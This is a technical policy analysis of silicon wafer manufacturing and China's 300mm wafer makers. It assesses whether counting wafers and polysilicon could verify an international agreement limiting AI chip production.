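**Dopant segregation.** Freezing silicon takes up dopant less readily than the melt does. The ratio of the concentration in the new solid to that in the liquid is the segregation coefficient, k, which is about 0.8 for boron and 0.35 for phosphorus. The rejected dopant builds up in the remaining melt, so the crystal becomes more heavily doped towards its lower end. If the melt stays well mixed, the concentration in the crystal is

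> C(g) = k C₀ (1 − g)^(k − 1)

where C₀ is the starting concentration in the melt and g is the fraction already frozen. By the time 80 per cent has frozen, the boron concentration has risen by 38 per cent from its value at the top of the crystal, and phosphorus has nearly tripled. A customer who accepts a 50 per cent spread could use all of that boron-doped crystal but only the phosphorus-doped part that grew from the first 46 per cent of the melt. Segregation also helps the grower, because k for iron is around one in 100,000 and nearly all the iron stays in the melt.

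**Voronkov's criterion.** Even a crystal without dislocations has small faults. Some sites in the lattice are empty (vacancies) and some atoms sit between sites (interstitials). In 1982 Vladimir Voronkov showed that which kind predominates depends on the ratio of the crystal's growth speed, v, to the temperature gradient, G, in the crystal just above the melt.

> v/G above about 0.14 mm²/(K·min): vacancies remain
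>
> v/G below it: interstitials remain

As the crystal cools, surplus vacancies gather into voids about 100 nanometres across, which show up as pits on a polished wafer. Surplus interstitials form dislocation loops, which generally do more harm. To avoid both, the grower must keep the ratio very close to the critical value, but published estimates of that value differ by around 10 per cent.

With a gradient of 3 kelvin per millimetre, the neutral speed is 0.42 millimetres a minute. But the rim of the crystal cools faster than the centre. If the gradient at the rim is 3.3 kelvin per millimetre, the neutral speed there is 0.46 millimetres a minute, and a crystal pulled at 0.42 will be close to neutral at the centre but have too many interstitials at the edge. The gradient is harder to even out in a wider crystal. Growers do it with carefully designed heat shields and years of trial runs, or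 they avoid the problem by pulling faster, accepting voids, and covering them with an epitaxial layer.

A hidden wafer plant would need few pullers, even though crystals grow slowly. At 0.42 millimetres a minute, a 1.5-metre crystal takes about 60 hours to grow. If the full cycle of melting, growth, cooling and cleaning takes four days, and each crystal yields 1,000 wafers that pass inspection, one puller supplies about 90,000 wafers a year and a dozen supply more than a million.

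### From crystal to wafer, and the machines it takes

The wafer maker trims the ends of the crystal, grinds it to 300 millimetres in diameter, and slices it with a web of fine wire. More grinding rounds the slices' fragile edges and levels their faces. Etching with acid or alkali then removes the layer that sawing and grinding have cracked. For double-side polishing, the slices sit in thin carriers between two rotating pads, which wear down both faces and keep them parallel. The front face then gets a finer polish, and chemical baths lift off particles and dissolve metals. To make an epitaxial wafer, a reactor heats the wafer to around 1,100°C and grows a few micrometres of new silicon on it from a gas, often trichlorosilane again. Lasers scan the finished surface for particles and pits, and optical instruments measure the wafer's shape.

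Foreign firms lead in most of the equipment, but Chinese suppliers exist for all of the items most often named as barriers:

| Item | Established makers | Chinese makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crystal pullers | PVA TePla (Germany); Shin-Etsu and SUMCO use their own designs | Jingsheng, Crystal Growth & Energy Equipment |
| Quartz crucibles | Shin-Etsu Quartz and SUMCO (Japan), Momentive (US) | Ojing, with Jiangsu Pacific Quartz supplying sand |
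| Double-side polishers | Lapmaster Wolters (Germany), SpeedFam (Japan) | Jingsheng |
| Inspection tools | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Skyverse |

Crystal pullers are probably the weakest barrier for China. Crystal Growth & Energy Equipment, a puller maker in Nanjing, was established enough to publish a prospectus for a Shanghai listing in 2022. Solar manufacturers also use Czochralski growth, and they already pull crystals of about the right width, since the largest common solar wafer is a 210mm square, 297mm from corner to corner. Solar cells tolerate far more oxygen and defects than chips do, so these crystals would not make good chip wafers. But China has thousands of machines, and many thousands of people, that grow wide single crystals without dislocations.

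Crucibles are made from unusually pure quartz sand, and Rubin notes that its production is heavily concentrated at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A crucible generally lasts for one run, so a wafer maker needs a steady supply. Chinese sand is good enough for much of the solar industry, but crucible makers have preferred imported sand for the inner layer, which touches the melt. A hidden plant would need few crucibles, however. At 1,000 wafers per crystal, 100 crucibles would be enough for 100,000 wafers, and a state could stockpile that many before an agreement began.

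Inspection equipment looks like the hardest to replace. A wafer maker that cannot detect particles a few tens of nanometres across cannot sort good wafers from bad or find out which step is producing the particles. KLA dominates the market for these instruments, and Chinese inspection tools are further behind than Chinese crystal growth equipment. A tool that a state has already bought will keep working for years if someone can maintain it, so export controls that begin with an agreement would come late.

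### Whether polysilicon tonnage would reveal hidden wafers

Every wafer starts as polysilicon, and Dingell and Moolenaar (2025), two members of the US Congress, told the Department of Commerce that wafer makers have no substitute for semiconductor-grade polysilicon. This suggests that if inspectors knew how much polysilicon a state had made and imported, they could calculate an upper limit on the number of wafers it had produced, including any from plants they had never seen.

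China's solar industry uses so much polysilicon that the supply can't usefully limit estimates of the country's wafer production. Secretly making 100,000 wafers a year would take 25 to 40 tonnes of polysilicon, which would fit in one or two shipping containers. China produced about 1.8 million tonnes in 2024, and an error of 0.1% in that figure would equal enough polysilicon for 4.6 to 7.3 million wafers. The White House puts polysilicon inventories at the end of that year at a record 400,000 tonnes, at least 10,000 times what the secret production would need.

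Most of that silicon is too impure for good wafers, so inspectors might count only the semiconductor grade. The amounts are then much smaller but still too large, since one per cent of the capacity of Xinhua's two lines is 180 tonnes, enough for at least 450,000 wafers. According to the sponsor's letter, some of Xinhua's output inevitably misses semiconductor grade, and the company sells it to solar customers. A producer helping a secret programme could therefore record good material as substandard and send it elsewhere, and inspectors would have to test the solar shipments to find out. A state would not even have to divert silicon from a known producer, since one large deposition reactor can make more than 40 tonnes a year and would not stand out in a country with so many.

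Trade records separate the grades of polysilicon poorly. *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs and Minimum Import Prices on Polysilicon* lists a single US tariff code for polysilicon, with the same minimum price of $21 a kilogram for every purity. China has applied anti-dumping duties to solar-grade polysilicon from the United States and South Korea since 2014 (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), so it has more reason to distinguish the grades at the border.

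Export destinations also suggest whether polysilicon is meant for solar panels or semiconductor wafers. Bernreuter Research's *US trade case to make or break Wacker's solar polysilicon unit* reports that exports fell by 60 per cent to China and 90 per cent to Malaysia, both large solar markets, but rose by 75 per cent to South Korea and 98 per cent to Singapore, where companies make semiconductor wafers. Such data help an analyst estimate what a country is buying, but they don't cover silicon that stays in the country where it was made.

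The test works better in a country with no solar manufacturing and no polysilicon plant. Fifty tonnes of semiconductor-grade polysilicon arriving there would need an explanation, and only a few foreign companies could have sold it. But these companies rely on solar sales to spread their fixed costs, as the White House and Silverado both stress, and Chinese competition has pushed solar prices below the cost of production. If Wacker or Hemlock gave up semiconductor polysilicon, Chinese companies would probably take over some of its customers, and a verifier would lose one of its best sources of sales records.

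Weighing silicon at a wafer plant that inspectors already know about is more promising, but it is hard to verify how much silicon is lost in production. Suppose a plant melts 1,000 tonnes a year and reports that half of it ends up in wafers, or 3.9 million of them. If the true share is 55 per cent, the plant has made 390,000 more wafers than it reported. To rule that out, inspectors would have to weigh the trimmed ends, rejected crystals and sludge, and it would be easier to count the wafers as they leave.

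### A usable wafer and a good one

Much of the difficulty described above is in making wafers that are all alike. To make a 300mm wafer on which some chips will work, a state needs a crystal without dislocations, roughly the right amount of dopant, and a surface flat and clean enough for fab machines to handle. Companies that have grown solar crystals and made smaller chip wafers could probably manage that within a few years. Wafers for advanced logic also need tight control of oxygen, voids, flatness and surface cleanliness across the whole disc.

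NSIG's experience shows how long the second task takes. The company has worked on 300mm wafers for more than ten years, yet it says China still has a shortage of them, especially in the middle and upper grades. It also says a customer takes one to two years to approve a new high-end wafer. NSIG aims to raise prime wafers to 80 to 85 per cent of its 300mm sales volume over the next year or two, so test wafers are still a substantial part of what it sells. Its gross margin on 300mm wafers was minus 15 per cent in 2025.

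Such losses would matter less to a government than to a company. A secret programme could make four wafers for every one it kept. To get 100,000 good wafers a year, it would then need 100 to 160 tonnes of polysilicon and four or five pullers, which would mean a larger but still feasible plant. It would still need to choose carefully which wafers to keep. A blank wafer costs on the order of a hundred dollars, but a finished wafer of advanced processors is worth many thousands and takes months of scarce machine time to make. A hidden defect in the blank can waste that value and machine time, so a maker with poor yields depends even more on good inspection.

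A state with no solar industry or wafer makers like China's has little reason to build all this in secret if it can still buy wafers before an agreement takes effect. A million wafers weigh about as much as five or six loaded shipping containers. Their polished surfaces slowly pick up haze and particles in storage, but cleaning or repolishing can restore many of the wafers.

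## China's 300mm wafer makers and advanced logic

Foreign sales records once covered almost every 300mm wafer that a Chinese fab could use. They now cover roughly half, and the share is falling. For an agreement on AI chips, the share for the whole country matters less than whether Chinese wafers are good enough for China's most advanced processor lines. There is little public evidence on that, and some of it conflicts.

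### How much of its own demand China meets

Silverado reports that Chinese firms' share of world wafer capacity rose from 3 per cent in 2020 to 28 per cent in 2025. These figures are estimates by Bernstein Research, a stock-market research firm, which expects 32 per cent in 2026. In October 2025, however, Bernstein's analyst David Dai told Nikkei Asia that China had around 15 per cent. The 28 per cent estimate is nearly twice that, so the shares are uncertain, although the two estimates may use different dates or wafer sizes.

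Capacity also differs from sales. Nine Chinese wafer companies had combined revenue of $2.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.0 billion in 2022, according to Silverado. SEMI, whose data come mostly from non-Chinese producers, put world wafer shipments in 2025 at $11.4 billion. If no sales are counted in both figures, Chinese firms earned about 19 per cent of the world's wafer revenue.

Lower prices explain part of the gap. A distributor of foreign wafers told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that Chinese makers were selling some 300mm wafers for $40 or less, when the price elsewhere was $60 to $80 and most leading foreign makers spent more than $50 to produce one. If Chinese wafers sold for two-thirds of the foreign price on average, 19 per cent of revenue would correspond to about a quarter of the wafers.

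The share of China's demand that its own plants meet is a more useful figure for a wafer count. Goldman Sachs estimated that production in China met 25 per cent of the country's 300mm demand in 2022, and in October 2025 it forecast 45 per cent for 2025 and more than 50 per cent by 2027. That demand includes wafers for fabs in China owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Dai put the share above 50 per cent for Chinese-owned chipmakers alone.

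Trade data give a rough check on how many of its 300mm wafers China makes itself. Silverado reports that China imported 839 tonnes of silicon wafers in the first four months of 2026. If these were all 300mm wafers weighing 128 grams each, that would be about 1.6 million a month. The true number of 300mm wafers is lower because the tonnage includes smaller wafers and some products from outside the chip industry. China's 300mm fabs should have capacity for 3.21 million wafers a month in 2026. If they run close to full, wafer plants in China must be supplying at least about half of their wafers.

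China exported almost 1,000 tonnes in the same four months, with Taiwan the largest destination by value. It was a net exporter by weight but a net importer by value, so imported wafers cost more per kilogram than exported ones. This is consistent with China still buying its most demanding grades abroad, though low Chinese prices would also explain some of the difference.

### What the makers can produce and what they sell

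Most company figures are self-reported, and the companies have reason to look large to investors. The table gives figures in 300mm wafers per month.

| Company | Capacity | Sales | Plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eswin | 650,000 in 2024; 1.2 million due in 2026 | Over 1 million | 1.8 million |
| NSIG | 850,000 in 2025 | Perhaps 480,000 to 710,000 in 2025 (estimate below) | Two projects due in 2027 |
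| Hangzhou Lion | – | 187,000 in the first half of 2026 | More epitaxial capacity |
| CCMC | 200,000 in its original plan | – | A further plant for 300,000 |
| Zhonghuan Advanced | – | – | 700,000 in Shenzhen |

**Eswin**, registered in Xi'an, is the largest of China's 300mm wafer makers. It says that a capacity of 1.2 million wafers a month would meet 40 per cent of Chinese demand, which implies total demand of 3 million a month. TrendForce's *China's 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (2026) reports that, by Eswin's account, its monthly output and sales have both passed a million. Reaching 1.8 million depends on a third plant, in Wuhan, where builders finished the main structure in May 2026 and equipment installation was due to start in October.

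Eswin's customers include the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The company says it also supplies Micron, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC, and that Samsung and SK Hynix are checking its wafers. It calls its wafers the default choice for new chip plants in China.

**NSIG** illustrates why capacity, output and sales need separate columns. In a reply to the Shanghai exchange, it said that its 300mm capacity rose by 31 per cent in 2025, its output by 63 per cent and its sales volume by 26 per cent. If it had sold everything it made in 2024, nearly a quarter of its 2025 output would have gone unsold. At the end of 2025 it held finished goods of all sizes worth 926 million yuan before write-downs, a quarter of its annual revenue. A verifier who counted only sales would miss the unsold wafers in the maker's warehouse.

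NSIG reports growth rates for its 300mm sales but not the number of wafers sold. Its 300mm revenue of about 2.5 billion yuan would equal about 480,000 wafers a month at the average prices Hangzhou Lion received in early 2026, or about 710,000 a month at $40 a wafer.

Its two expansion projects are in Taiyuan and Shanghai. By 2027, Taiyuan is due to have equipment to grow crystals for 600,000 wafers a month but to slice and polish only 200,000, while Shanghai is due to add equipment to slice and polish 400,000. Taiyuan will presumably ship the remaining crystals to Shanghai, so inspectors would have to account for crystals as well as finished wafers. Some of this equipment may already be counted in the 850,000.

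**Hangzhou Lion** publishes the most useful numbers. TrendForce reports that it sold 1.12 million 300mm wafers in the first half of 2026, including 515,500 epitaxial wafers, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Dividing revenue by the number of wafers sold gives an average price of about 333 yuan ($49) for a polished wafer and 795 yuan ($117) for an epitaxial one. Lion also makes power chips, which use epitaxial wafers too, so the increase in epitaxial wafers may not mean an increase in wafers for processors.

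**CCMC**, in Hangzhou, grew out of the Japanese group Ferrotec. CCMC's *Reply to the Review Inquiry Letter on Its Initial Public Offering* (2023) traces the business to 2002, when Ferrotec's Shanghai subsidiary acquired a production line and process technology for small wafers from Toshiba Ceramics. CCMC says it developed its 300mm process itself and finished its first 300mm polished wafer in December 2019. It originally planned to make 2.4 million 300mm wafers a year, 600,000 of them epitaxial. Other Ferrotec companies sell it crystal pullers and crucibles, which gives it unusually close access to the equipment a new plant would need. TrendForce reports that CCMC's revenue rose by 58 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that a plant for another 3.6 million polished wafers a year was 65 per cent built.

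**Zhonghuan Advanced** is the chip-wafer business of TCL Zhonghuan, which also makes solar wafers. Its sales volume rose 64 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Silverado, compared with 244 per cent for Eswin and 111 per cent for NSIG's 300mm wafers. TCL Zhonghuan announced the Shenzhen plant in July 2026 and expects construction to take five years. The planned 700,000 wafers a month include test and dummy wafers, so the plant's capacity for prime wafers will be smaller.

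**Shanghai Advanced Silicon Technology** competes with NSIG in 300mm epitaxial wafers. NSIG lists it with Eswin, Lion and another Shanghai firm among the companies that plan to expand in this product, and expects prices to fall as a result. NSIG now expects its newer 300mm subsidiary to make a profit in 2027 instead of 2026.

Years of losses have not slowed this expansion. Eswin lost 738 million yuan in 2024 on revenue of 2.12 billion, while the state waived import taxes on production equipment and pressed chipmakers to buy locally. *China's silicon wafer makers report profit gains of varying quality* (Hsiao, 2026) found that several makers of chip wafers reported profits for the first half of 2026, though some owed much of their improved results to one-off items.

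### Whether China is reaching its 70 per cent target

China wants its chipmakers to get more than 70 per cent of their wafers from domestic plants in 2026, according to Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*. The May 2026 article relies on unnamed sources, who call the target an "unspoken mandate" to use local 300mm wafers and expect China to meet it.

"Advanced" in the headline refers to the 300mm size, as opposed to the 200mm wafers in which China is already largely self-reliant, so the target does not mean that 70 per cent of the wafers for advanced chips will be Chinese. One industry executive told Nikkei Asia that local wafers are already good enough for older kinds of chip, but that chipmakers trying to make more advanced ones still need the leading foreign suppliers.

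The target is easier to reach if it covers only Chinese-owned fabs. In the SEMI forecast that NSIG cites, these account for about 2.5 million of the 3.21 million wafers a month. Seventy per cent would be 1.75 million for the Chinese-owned fabs and about 2.25 million for all fabs.

By August 2026 Eswin was selling more than a million wafers a month and Lion nearly 190,000. NSIG's 300mm shipments had grown by more than 90 per cent in the first quarter, so it was probably selling most of what it could make. Together, the three were therefore selling about 1.7 to 2 million a month, not counting CCMC, Zhonghuan Advanced and the smaller makers. Some of these wafers were exported, and some were test wafers. The target looks achievable for Chinese-owned fabs and less likely to be met for all fabs in the country, but no published figure from the second half of 2026 confirms either.

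### Which chips Chinese wafers are good enough for

A chipmaker approves each supplier's wafers for a particular process, so a company can be a large supplier to SMIC without having any wafers approved for SMIC's most advanced process. Names such as 28nm and 7nm refer to generations of processes, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The evidence that Chinese wafers have been approved is weaker for newer processes.

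Chinese makers sell many test wafers. NSIG includes them in its totals for both polished and epitaxial wafers, and its target for prime wafers implies that test wafers are still more than a fifth of its 300mm sales. Clark Tseng, an analyst at SEMI, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that chipmakers outside China were believed to use Chinese wafers mainly for test runs, though he thought this could soon change. Eswin's sales to TSMC are therefore weak evidence that TSMC uses Eswin's wafers in production on its leading processes. TSMC could be using them for test runs, or for production on its many older processes.

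Chinese makers have gone furthest in memory. Dai said that self-sufficiency was higher in memory than in chipmaking generally, and both CXMT and YMTC are major customers of Eswin. NSIG says that its 300mm polished wafers go mainly into memory. Polished wafers account for about 63 per cent of its 300mm revenue and, because they are cheaper than epitaxial wafers, a larger share of units sold.

High-bandwidth memory also uses polished wafers. If CXMT can make it on Chinese wafers, foreign sales records cannot limit estimates of how much of it China produces.

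An executive with direct knowledge told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that most Chinese chipmakers had largely switched to domestic wafers after they finished checking them in the previous year or two. No published report disputes this for mature logic processes, and wafer prices of $40 suggest a crowded market.

Gokul Hariharan of JP Morgan told Nikkei Asia that newcomers can compete fairly easily in wafers for older processes, but that cutting-edge chips require very different expertise. NSIG claims to have much of that expertise already.

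### The evidence on SMIC's 7nm-class lines

Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and some companies linked to Huawei are sharply expanding production of chips roughly on a par with 7nm and even 5nm to meet Chinese demand for AI computing. These production lines would matter most for an agreement on AI chips. The article also reports that "some" advanced chipmaking would still need foreign wafers, but it doesn't name the fabs, the process or the suppliers.

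The best evidence on the other side is NSIG's July 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The company says it is the only domestic supplier of high-end wafers for advanced processes to many of China's main fabs, and that its customers have qualified its products and receive them in volume. It adds that for some high-end products, no customer has yet approved a domestic rival's version. It also says it works with its largest customers to develop wafers while those customers are still developing their processes.

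NSIG had a strong incentive to stress its strengths because it was explaining its continued losses to the exchange. But a listed company takes a legal risk if it lies to its regulator, and NSIG's auditors reported no major inconsistency between its statements and what they had learned during the audit.

The claim is vague because NSIG names neither a customer nor a process generation. The industry has no fixed definition of "advanced process", which can mean 28nm or 14nm as well as 7nm, and can include the newest memory. In the same reply, NSIG lists high-specification wafers for powerful logic chips as a research focus, which suggests that it does not yet have everything such chips need.

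CCMC's filing is similarly ambiguous. It describes the company's role within Ferrotec as producing large wafers that "can be used" for advanced processes. This describes an intended use, and a customer's approval for a named process would be much better evidence.

NSIG and Nikkei Asia's sources could both be right, because a fab can use Chinese wafers for some products and Japanese wafers for others on the same line. SMIC has asked the companies that design its chips to accept domestic wafers, to help check them across different applications, which suggests it is switching product by product. Even after approving a Chinese wafer, it would make sense for SMIC to keep buying foreign ones while it can, since a defect in a $100 wafer can ruin a far more valuable processor.

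Chinese wafers are probably already used in production for some of the newer logic chips China makes. It is not known whether SMIC could run its 7nm-class lines on Chinese wafers alone without a serious loss of yield. If NSIG's account is accurate, the answer may depend only on NSIG, because the other makers have not progressed as far.

National self-supply figures cannot show where the advanced lines get their wafers, because these lines are too small a part of the total. If they start 50,000 wafers a month, they account for 2 per cent of the capacity of Chinese-owned fabs. China could meet its 70 per cent target while importing every wafer for these lines, since the remaining 30 per cent would be 750,000 wafers a month. But NSIG could also supply all 50,000 with about 6 per cent of its capacity. At Lion's prices, NSIG's 2025 revenue from epitaxial wafers would correspond to about 95,000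 wafers a month, though many of those were for power chips, older logic or testing.

Prices suggest that the best wafers are harder to replace. TrendForce reported that when Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and GlobalWafers raised prices in May 2026, standard 300mm wafers went up by 5 to 8 per cent and special wafers for AI and high-performance computing by 18 to 22 per cent. If Chinese makers could readily supply the special wafers, the foreign firms would have found it harder to impose such an increase, at least on customers willing to buy from China. The price rises also give Chinese fabs another reason to approve domestic wafers quickly.

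### What self-supply does to a count of foreign sales

Holding demand constant shows the effect on the wafer bound most clearly. Suppose a country needs 36 million 300mm wafers a year, close to Eswin's implied figure for China, that foreign suppliers' records are perfect, and that inspectors know domestic output to within 5 per cent.

| Share made at home | Wafers in foreign records | Wafers missing from them | Effect of a 5% error in domestic output |
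| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2% | 35.3 million | 0.7 million | 36,000 |
| 25% | 27.0 million | 9.0 million | 450,000 |
| 45% | 19.8 million | 16.2 million | 810,000 |
| 70% | 10.8 million | 25.2 million | 1,260,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 36.0 million | 1,800,000 |

When the domestic share was 2 per cent, inspectors could almost ignore domestic plants. At the 25 per cent that China had reached in 2022, the error in counting those plants' wafers was already large enough to supply a line of 37,000 wafer starts a month. At 70 per cent, it could supply a line of 105,000. Foreign records would then cover only a minor part of the wafer count, and inspectors would do most of their work inside the country they are checking.

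If China gave inspectors no access to its wafer plants, they could not use a margin of 5 per cent and would have to assume that each plant ran at full capacity. For NSIG alone, the gap between stated capacity and estimated sales in 2025 is 1.7 to 4.4 million wafers a year.

Inspectors can recover a little of the lost information from exports. When a Chinese maker sells to UMC or Micron, the buyer has a record that the Chinese government does not control, so inspectors can deduct those wafers with some confidence. These records provide no check on the wafers that stay in China.

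Wafer counting would work much better if China's advanced logic lines depended on foreign wafers. Inspectors could then ignore the national total and count only the wafers that those lines can use. If the lines imported 600,000 wafers a year, a 1 per cent error would be 6,000 wafers. This would work even if Chinese memory makers used only domestic wafers, because an AI accelerator needs a processor as well as memory, so a limit on processors also limits complete accelerators.

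This narrower count would fail abruptly, because a single Chinese maker with approval for the 7nm-class process and some spare capacity would be enough to remove the limit on advanced logic. National self-supply, by contrast, rises by a few percentage points a year and loosens the bound gradually. A government that badly wanted the chips might use unapproved wafers in a hidden fab, accepting lower quality and more scrap. A stockpile of foreign wafers would also remove the limit for as long as it lasted.

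Wrongly assuming that China still needs foreign wafers would do much more harm than the opposite mistake, so a verifier should plan as if Chinese wafers can be used in China's 7nm-class lines and treat any evidence of continued dependence as a bonus.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A fab keeps a list of approved suppliers for each process, and SMIC's list for its 7nm-class process would show whether any Chinese wafer makers are approved for it. Records of wafer deliveries to the buildings that house the 7nm-class production lines would be better evidence, because an approved supplier may rarely get orders.

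Without access to SMIC, the foreign wafer makers are the next best source. If their deliveries of logic wafers to a 7nm-class fab fell to almost nothing and the fab kept producing for longer than its stocks could last, it would have to be using Chinese wafers or foreign ones bought through somebody else. If deliveries instead grew in step with the fab's output, that would show that SMIC prefers foreign wafers, which is weaker evidence about whether it could manage without them. An embargo on foreign wafers would test that properly, but it would also push Chinese makers to close any remaining gap.

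Chip designers that agreed to let SMIC use domestic wafers also know which of their products switched and whether yields fell. Some of them sell to customers outside China, who may ask about the change.

The Shanghai exchange, which regulates NSIG, has already asked the company to break down its wafers' prices, costs and margins by application, including logic and memory. NSIG replied that polished wafers go mainly to memory and epitaxial wafers to logic and power chips, but gave no separate breakdown for its 300mm products. Sales figures for prime epitaxial wafers by process generation would be far more informative, even without customers' names.

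## Telling leading-edge wafers from memory and legacy wafers

If inspectors counted only the wafers for advanced logic, the total would be far smaller, so the same percentage error would amount to fewer wafers. In November 2025 SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, said world demand for wafers for logic at 5nm and below was roughly 500,000 a month, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That is 6 million a year, out of perhaps 100 million 300mm wafers of all kinds. A 1 per cent error would then be 60,000 wafers instead of a million.

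Hashimoto also told analysts that wafers are less interchangeable than people assume, because those for 28nm or 40nm chips are much easier to make than leading-edge ones. But a count of leading-edge wafers alone is valid only if advanced fabs cannot also use the easier ones.

### What a chipmaker specifies

A chipmaker and a wafer maker agree on a list of properties with a limit for each. SEMI (2017) standardises the format and some of the requirements in its *Specification for Silicon Epitaxial Wafers*, but notes that the design of the chip and the process determines the specification a customer needs.

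An epitaxial layer gives transistors silicon with almost no voids and very little oxygen, and the wafer maker can dope it differently from the crystal underneath. SEMI's standard covers layers up to 25 micrometres thick for integrated circuits. Layers for advanced logic are usually a few micrometres thick and must be even in thickness. A patent reposted by IPIQ, *Flat epitaxial wafer having minimal thickness variation*, claims layers of 0.3 to 1 micrometre whose thickness differs by at most 1 per cent between opposite sides of the wafer. The wafer turns as the layer grows, and the maker times the growth to end on a whole number of turns so that both sides get the same amount of gas.

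Doping determines resistivity, which measures how strongly the silicon resists a current. Transistors typically sit in silicon with a resistivity of around 10 ohm-centimetres. The polished wafer that Silicon Valley Microelectronics sells has a resistivity of only 0.01 to 0.02 ohm-centimetres, which takes thousands of times as much boron. Transistors would not work properly in silicon that conducts so well, but it makes a good base for an epitaxial layer. The base drains away stray currents that could cause latch-up, a short circuit through neighbouring transistors that lasts until the power goes off.

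Chipmakers also set a range for the wafer's oxygen content. Oxygen strengthens the wafer, which matters particularly for 3D NAND, the stacked flash memory used for storage, because its hundreds of layers of film pull on the wafer and can bend it.

The fins that form transistors in a 7nm-class process stand roughly 30 nanometres apart, so a single void about 100 nanometres across can damage three or four of them. Makers of DRAM, the working memory of computers, generally use polished wafers from crystals grown with very few voids, rather than covering voids with an epitaxial layer. Another option is annealing, which means heating the finished wafer to remove voids near its surface. BCC Research, a market-research firm, describes SUMCO's annealed wafers as suited to next-generation CMOS, the kind of circuit used in processors.

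Flatness matters because a lithography machine can keep a pattern sharp only within a narrow range of heights, the depth of focus:

> depth of focus ≈ k λ / NA²

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the optics collect), and k is a factor usually somewhat below one. For an EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, λ/NA² is 124 nanometres, and for the newest machines, with an aperture of 0.55, it is 45 nanometres. Focusing errors and uneven films use up most of the depth of focus, leaving perhaps 10 or 20 nanometres for unevenness in the wafer itself.

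The usual measure is site flatness, or SFQR. The wafer maker divides the front of the wafer into rectangles about the size of the area the lithography machine exposes at once, fits a flat plane to each, and measures the distance between the highest and lowest points relative to that plane. This leaves out any slope, which the machine can correct by tilting the wafer. In a survey described in a talk published by NIST (2005), the US standards institute, some respondents wanted an SFQR about equal to the process generation, and others accepted about 40 per cent more. By that rule, a 28nm process needs an SFQR of 28 to 39 nanometres. The rule no longer works for the newest processes, because names such as "5nm" don't correspond to the size of any feature on the chip.

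Polishing wears down a wafer's rim faster than its middle, so the surface curves away at the edge. This edge roll-off puts the outermost chips out of focus. The outer 5 millimetres hold 6.6 per cent of a 300mm wafer's area, so chipmakers want the wafer to be flat as close to the edge as possible. The rim where the specification does not apply is called the edge exclusion. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry's roadmap narrowed it from 2 to 1.5 millimetres at the 65nm generation. Silicon Valley Microelectronics' wafer has an exclusion of 3 millimetres.

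Nanotopography is a gentler unevenness, which SEMI's *Guide for Reporting Wafer Nanotopography* defines as dips, bumps and waves roughly 0.2 to 20 millimetres across, with heights from a few nanometres to several hundred. When a fab polishes a film flat, it removes more of it over the bumps than over the dips, so the remaining film varies in thickness.

A particle can block part of a pattern or break a wire, so specifications limit the number of particles above a given size. Silicon Valley Microelectronics allows up to 50 particles of 120 nanometres or larger, while wafers for advanced logic must pass counts that include particles as small as about 20 nanometres.

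Chipmakers keep their actual limits confidential. The values below are rough, and individual processes differ enough that neighbouring columns overlap.

| Property | Advanced logic | DRAM | 3D NAND | Mature logic (28–65nm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual wafer | Epitaxial | Polished, very few voids | Polished | Polished or epitaxial |
| Resistivity around the transistors (ohm-cm) | 5–20 | 5–20 | 5–20 | 1–20 |
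| Oxygen in the crystal (atoms per million) | 8–13 | 8–13 | 10–15 | 10–15 |
| Site flatness (nm) | 10–20 | 15–30 | 25–50 | 30–90 |
| Edge exclusion (mm) | 1–2 | 1–2 | About 2 | 2–3 |
| Nanotopography over 2 mm (nm) | 3–5 | 5–8 | 5–10 | 10–20 |
| Smallest particle counted (nm) | 20–30 | 25–40 | 35–50 | 45–90 |

### How much of the demand is leading-edge

SEMI (2025) links AI demand to epitaxial wafers for leading-edge logic and polished wafers for HBM but does not give shipment numbers for each, so SUMCO's estimates are more useful. In November 2025, Hashimoto estimated that HBM used 200,000 to 250,000 wafers a month worldwide, in addition to the 500,000 for logic at 5nm and below. He gave the total as 600,000 to 700,000, slightly less than the sum of the two figures. He said leading-edge wafers made up around 20 per cent of SUMCO's revenue from 300mm wafers.

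The leading-edge share of all 300mm wafers is much smaller than 20 per cent. Hashimoto expected total 300mm demand to approach 10 million wafers a month by 2028. If demand grows until then at the rate SEMI forecasts for wafers of all sizes, it was about 8.3 million a month in 2025, and the leading-edge share was 7 to 9 per cent. SUMCO's revenue share is higher because leading-edge wafers cost more and SUMCO has an especially large share of the logic wafer market.

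The share has probably risen since. Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports record 300mm shipments on strong AI demand but gives no updated percentage. In February 2026, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of another call, Hashimoto estimated that AI servers used 500,000 to 600,000 DRAM wafers a month and would need 1.5 million within three to four years. That is at least twice his earlier figure for HBM, so a count of HBM wafers would miss much of the memory in AI servers. SEMI (2026) reports that AI-related demand now also extends to wafers for power devices and photonics.

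"Leading-edge" also has no fixed meaning. In 2018 SUMCO applied it to logic at 10nm and below and to memory at about 16nm and below. By mid-2025 the company was describing the fast-growing part of logic as 7nm or lower, according to *Sumco Corporation*, a transcript of its second-quarter call. Three months later it said 5nm or lower. An agreement that used the industry's term would stop counting China's 7nm-class lines as the term shifted to smaller nodes, so it would need to set its own fixed limits on flatness, particles and other wafer properties.

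Wafer plants can also change categories. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) has approved a plan for SUMCO to convert existing lines to high-precision 300mm wafers, with a subsidy of up to 19.3 billion yen. The converted lines should be able to finish 219,000 wafers a month from March 2031. Inspectors who had classified those plants as mature-grade suppliers would need to reclassify them.

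### Whether the tightest specification means advanced logic

An order for very flat, very clean wafers is weak evidence of advanced logic, because several other products need them too.

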